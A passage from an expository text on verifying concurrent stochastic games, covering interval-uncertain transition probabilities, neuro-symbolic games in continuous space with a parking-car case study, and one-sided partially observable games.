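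Nature and the blocking player have the same goal, so they can form a coalition that picks one of the allowed distributions after each pair of actions. The coalition needs only the extreme distributions, and there are finitely many of those, so the interval game is equivalent to an ordinary concurrent stochastic game with some extra states, which the program never has to build. The robust value therefore exists, and the estimates still converge to it from below, but the program's stopping test still gives no error bound.

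The paper also states that each player always has an optimal memoryless strategy. The snowball game without slipping is a counterexample, because nature has no choice to make there and the hider can only approach the value of 1.

Graph analysis works as before because the paper requires every possible transition to have a lower bound above 0. Without this rule, nature could delete transitions. If the interval for getting home started at 0, for example, nature could choose 0, and a thrower who always waited would keep the hider from ever getting home.

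### When the order of choice matters

The definition lets nature choose the probabilities after the players have fixed their strategies. The value is easier to compute if nature chooses first, since that leaves an ordinary game to solve. The paper proves that both orders give the same value if each pair of actions in each state has its own intervals, and nature can choose probabilities within them independently of the rest.

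The order can matter when one unknown number affects several transitions. Suppose a player picks one of two doors and gets two tries at it. On each try, the left door opens with probability p and the right door with probability 1 − p, where p is between 0.2 and 0.8.

- If nature chooses p first and the player knows it, the player takes the better door. Nature does best with p = 0.5, and the player succeeds with probability 0.75.
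- If the player has to choose a strategy first, the best one is to toss a coin. Nature replies with p = 0.2 or p = 0.8, and the player succeeds with probability 0.66.
- If the modeller ignores the link and gives each door its own interval from 0.2 to 0.8, nature sets both doors to 0.2, and the guarantee falls to 0.36.

Separate intervals are therefore safe but can be very pessimistic. The robot models have this problem because a single error rate applies across the whole grid, but the interval version lets nature choose a different rate for each position and pair of moves.

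A round limit can make the robust value more pessimistic. Suppose one successor certainly leads to the target in two rounds, and another leads there in one round with probability 1/2 and otherwise never does. Nature prefers the first successor with one round left and the second with two rounds left. Because nature may switch between them during a play, the robust value can be lower than the value under any fixed probabilities. Without a round limit, nature gains nothing by switching.

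### How much a small uncertainty costs

The experiments used models from the earlier case studies and let every probability other than 0 and 1 vary, by 0.01 in either direction in most models. These are some of the results for coalitions that maximise a probability or a reward.

| Query | Exact probabilities | Intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, side 4, 4 rounds | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Robots, side 8, 8 rounds | 0.66 | 0.58 |
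| Robots, side 12, 12 rounds | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Radio jamming, 4 channels, 12 slots | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Futures market, 48 months (profit) | 4.85 | 4.70 |

An uncertainty of one percentage point per transition lowers the robot's result by ten points on the largest of these grids, because the errors add up over 12 rounds. Intervals this narrow are hard to get from data alone. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 26,500 observations are enough to estimate one probability to within 0.01 with 99% confidence. The guarantee for the whole game also requires all the intervals to contain their true probabilities simultaneously.

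The results for coalitions that minimise a reward, however, are not worst cases for those coalitions. On a grid of side 12, robot 1's expected number of steps falls from 13.15 to 12.84 when intervals replace exact probabilities. An adversarial nature would make the journey longer, so nature must be choosing probabilities that favour robot 1.

The calculation is sometimes faster with uncertain probabilities. For the ALOHA model with b_max = 5, the interval version took 327 sweeps and 4,261 seconds, compared with 343 sweeps and 4,670 seconds for the version without intervals.

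For equilibria, the guarantees are weaker. Nature minimises the sum of the payoffs, not each player's own payoff, so a candidate can fail the robustness test described earlier. In the paper's example, p can be anything from 0.2 to 0.4:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| **B** | 0.2, 0.7 | 2p, 1 − p |

If both players choose B, the sum is 1 + p, so nature picks p = 0.2 and the payoffs are (0.4, 0.8). Neither player gains by switching to A. But if p is 0.4, player 2 gets 0.6 and would get 0.7 by switching to A, so the test rejects this candidate. If no candidate passes, the program stops without an answer.

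### Games in continuous space

*Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) studies two agents that move in a continuous environment and perceive it through neural networks. Each network is a classifier that turns the exact situation into one of finitely many percepts, such as "the other car is in the top left cell". Ordinary rules then determine which actions are available and how the agents' internal states change.

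The state space is infinite, but the networks divide it into finitely many regions. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the input is a point in the plane, each unit in the first layer switches on or off across a straight line. Ten units divide the plane into at most 56 pieces, and the class scores of a network with one hidden layer are linear on each piece. The boundaries between percepts are therefore straight, and every region is a polytope, which a program can store as a list of linear inequalities.

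Value iteration stores one number per region, but it may have to split the regions as it goes. Suppose a car on a road of length 4 perceives only which quarter it is in, and moves 0.5 per round. All points in the first quarter look the same, but a move to the right takes only some of them into the second quarter. In each sweep, the program does the following:

1. Split the regions until, for every pair of actions, all points in a region have successors in the same regions as each other.
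2. Pick one point in each region and solve its matrix game. The result holds for the whole region.

On this road, the program cuts each quarter in half and then needs no further cuts. If the car moved 0.3 per round, the road would end up in 40 pieces. With some step lengths, the program would keep making new cuts forever. Yan and colleagues prove that the estimates have finitely many regions after every sweep, but the true value function may have infinitely many.

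Yan and colleagues also prove that, for discounted rewards, the game has a value and the estimates converge to it. Discounting multiplies a reward received k rounds later by βᵏ, where β is below 1. As in Shapley's original model, the equations then have only one solution, even if the game has end components. The error is at most β/(1 − β) times the largest change in the last sweep. They warn that their stopping test doesn't guarantee the chosen accuracy, but a program that compared the estimates in every region could use this bound to guarantee it. The results don't cover the undiscounted probability of reaching a target, which most rPATL formulas involve.

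### The parking example

In the case study, two cars move in a square of side 4 with two parking spots. Car 1's goal is to park without a crash, and car 2's goal is to crash into it. Each car perceives positions as cells of a 4 by 4 grid and moves 0.5 per round. Car 1 gets 1,000 for reaching its spot safely and −1,000 for a crash on the way. The study sets β = 0.6.

Yan and colleagues computed the regions for a small neural network with ten hidden units, but for value iteration they used a simpler linear classifier whose cells form a regular grid. Each car's square has 8 by 8 cells, which gives 4,096 regions for each of the two spots that car 1 may be heading for. The Python prototype took 46 sweeps and 3,825 seconds. PRISM-games solved a finite robot game with about 40 times as many states in 745 seconds.

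Some of car 1's moves look odd. In one area where a crash is unavoidable, the car turns away from its spot because discounting makes a later crash count less. In another, it drives to a place where the rules may let it switch to the other spot.

Two modelling choices limit how far the result applies to real cars. First, the rewards depend on percepts, so a "crash" means that car 1 perceives both cars in the same cell. If the network missed a real collision, the analysis would miss it too. The theory would let a modeller define crashes by true positions instead. Second, the strategies may use the exact state, although a real car would have only its network's output.

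*Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) extends the model to players with separate goals and a limited number of rounds. It shows that backward induction can return arbitrarily bad equilibria, and proposes an approximation that improves an equilibrium by solving a series of nonlinear programs.

### When a player can't see the whole state

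In a one-sided partially observable game, one player has incomplete information and the other sees everything. The first player acts on a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states.

Suppose the hider in the snowball game has one round to get home and doesn't know whether the thrower has a snowball. The hider believes there is one with probability b. If there is none, running always succeeds and hiding always fails. A hider who runs with probability p can guarantee

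b · min(p, 1 − p) + (1 − b) · p.

The hider's best strategy is to run every time if b is below 1/2, and to toss a coin if b is above 1/2. The value is the larger of 1 − b and 1/2. A hider who could see whether there was a snowball would succeed with probability 1 − b/2, so at b = 1/2, not having this information lowers the guaranteed probability of success from 3/4 to 1/2.

There are infinitely many beliefs, so a program can't store a value for each. But every strategy of the hider gives a guarantee that is a straight line in b, and the value at each belief is given by the highest line there. Any set of strategies therefore gives a lower bound for all beliefs. The value curve also never rises above a straight line between two of its points, which gives an upper bound. The values at b = 0 and b = 1 alone give the upper bound 1 − b/2. Adding the value at b = 1/2 makes the bound exact.

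*Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) describes a method that keeps upper and lower bounds on the value function and tightens them by solving a one-round game at selected beliefs. The error is at most the gap between the bounds.

*Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023) adds neural perception to this setting. *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2024) builds on a method that approximates the values using polyhedral regions of the continuous space. A complete strategy can take a lot of memory, so the 2024 paper computes strategies during play instead.

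One-sided games can also represent linked uncertainties, as in the door example. If nature secretly sets p to 0.2 or 0.8 at the start, the player can guarantee 0.66, which is more than separate intervals would allow. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) uses one-sided games to study planning when the true model is one of several.

The cautious assumption that the opponent sees everything means the player's guarantee also holds against opponents who see less. If both players lack information, each has to reason about what the other believes, and Yan and colleagues knew of no general algorithm for computing values in such games.
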